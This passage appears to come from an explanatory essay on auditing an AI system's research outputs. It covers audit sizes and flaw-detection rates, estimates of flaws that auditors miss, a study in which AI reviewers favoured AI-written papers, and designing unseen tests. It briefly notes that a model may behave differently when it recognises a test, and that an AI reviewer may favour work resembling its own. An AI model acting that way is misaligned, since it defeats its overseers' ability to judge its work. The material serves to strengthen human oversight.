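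With a larger audit of 120 outputs and a threshold of 13 flaws, the organiser would notice the change more often, about 95% of the time, with false alarms still at about 4%. At an hour and a half per output, this audit would take 180 hours, compared with 90 for the smaller one and 990 for reading all 660 outputs. Combining two successive audits of 60 would work nearly as well, but the system might train on faulty ratings before the second audit is finished.

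These calculations assume that the organiser already knows how many flaws to expect. If one audit finds four flaws and the next finds nine, the difference could easily be chance. The organiser should therefore run a larger audit before training begins, to measure the starting rate accurately.

The approval rate can help to explain a bad audit. The audit would also find about nine flaws if the juniors were as good as ever but the system produced 385 flawed outputs instead of 200. The approval rate would then fall to about 51% instead of rising to 66%. When an audit finds more flaws, a rise in approvals suggests that the juniors are missing more, while a fall suggests that the system's work has got worse. A fall could also mean that juniors have started rejecting more sound work, so seniors should audit a few rejected outputs too.

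### Flaws that auditors also miss

The audit also assumes that seniors recognise every flaw they read. Suppose they would recognise the original 40 but none of the 60 additional ones. After training, an audit of 60 outputs would then find about 3.6 flaws, slightly fewer than the four it found before. Approvals would also have risen, but more than twice as many flawed outputs would have passed. Wen and colleagues similarly warn developers who spot-check their own models that they can be misled like anyone else.

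If two seniors audit the same outputs separately, the organiser can roughly estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose each finds six flaws and four are the same. Together they have found eight, and a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 6 / 4, or nine. This estimate assumes that they miss flaws independently, and it leaves out flaws that neither can recognise, so the organiser should choose seniors from different schools of thought and treat the result as a minimum.

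An AI auditor might have a different blind spot, but it could also favour work that resembles its own. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compared AI-written and human-written papers on matched topics. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the human-written papers won only 19% of the comparisons. People made 30 judgments on the 15 pairs where AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper, preferring the human-written paper in 57% and the AI-written one in 33%. With so few judgments, people's preference for the human-written papers could be due to chance, but there is little sign that they shared the AI reviewers' strong preference.

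Some of the auditors' time should therefore go to collecting new evidence. For a few randomly chosen outputs, a senior could design a test that the AI system has not seen and have a junior run it. For example, if a paper reports that training made a model more honest, the junior could question the model in a setting the paper does not mention. A persuasive write-up can't change the model's answers, although the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
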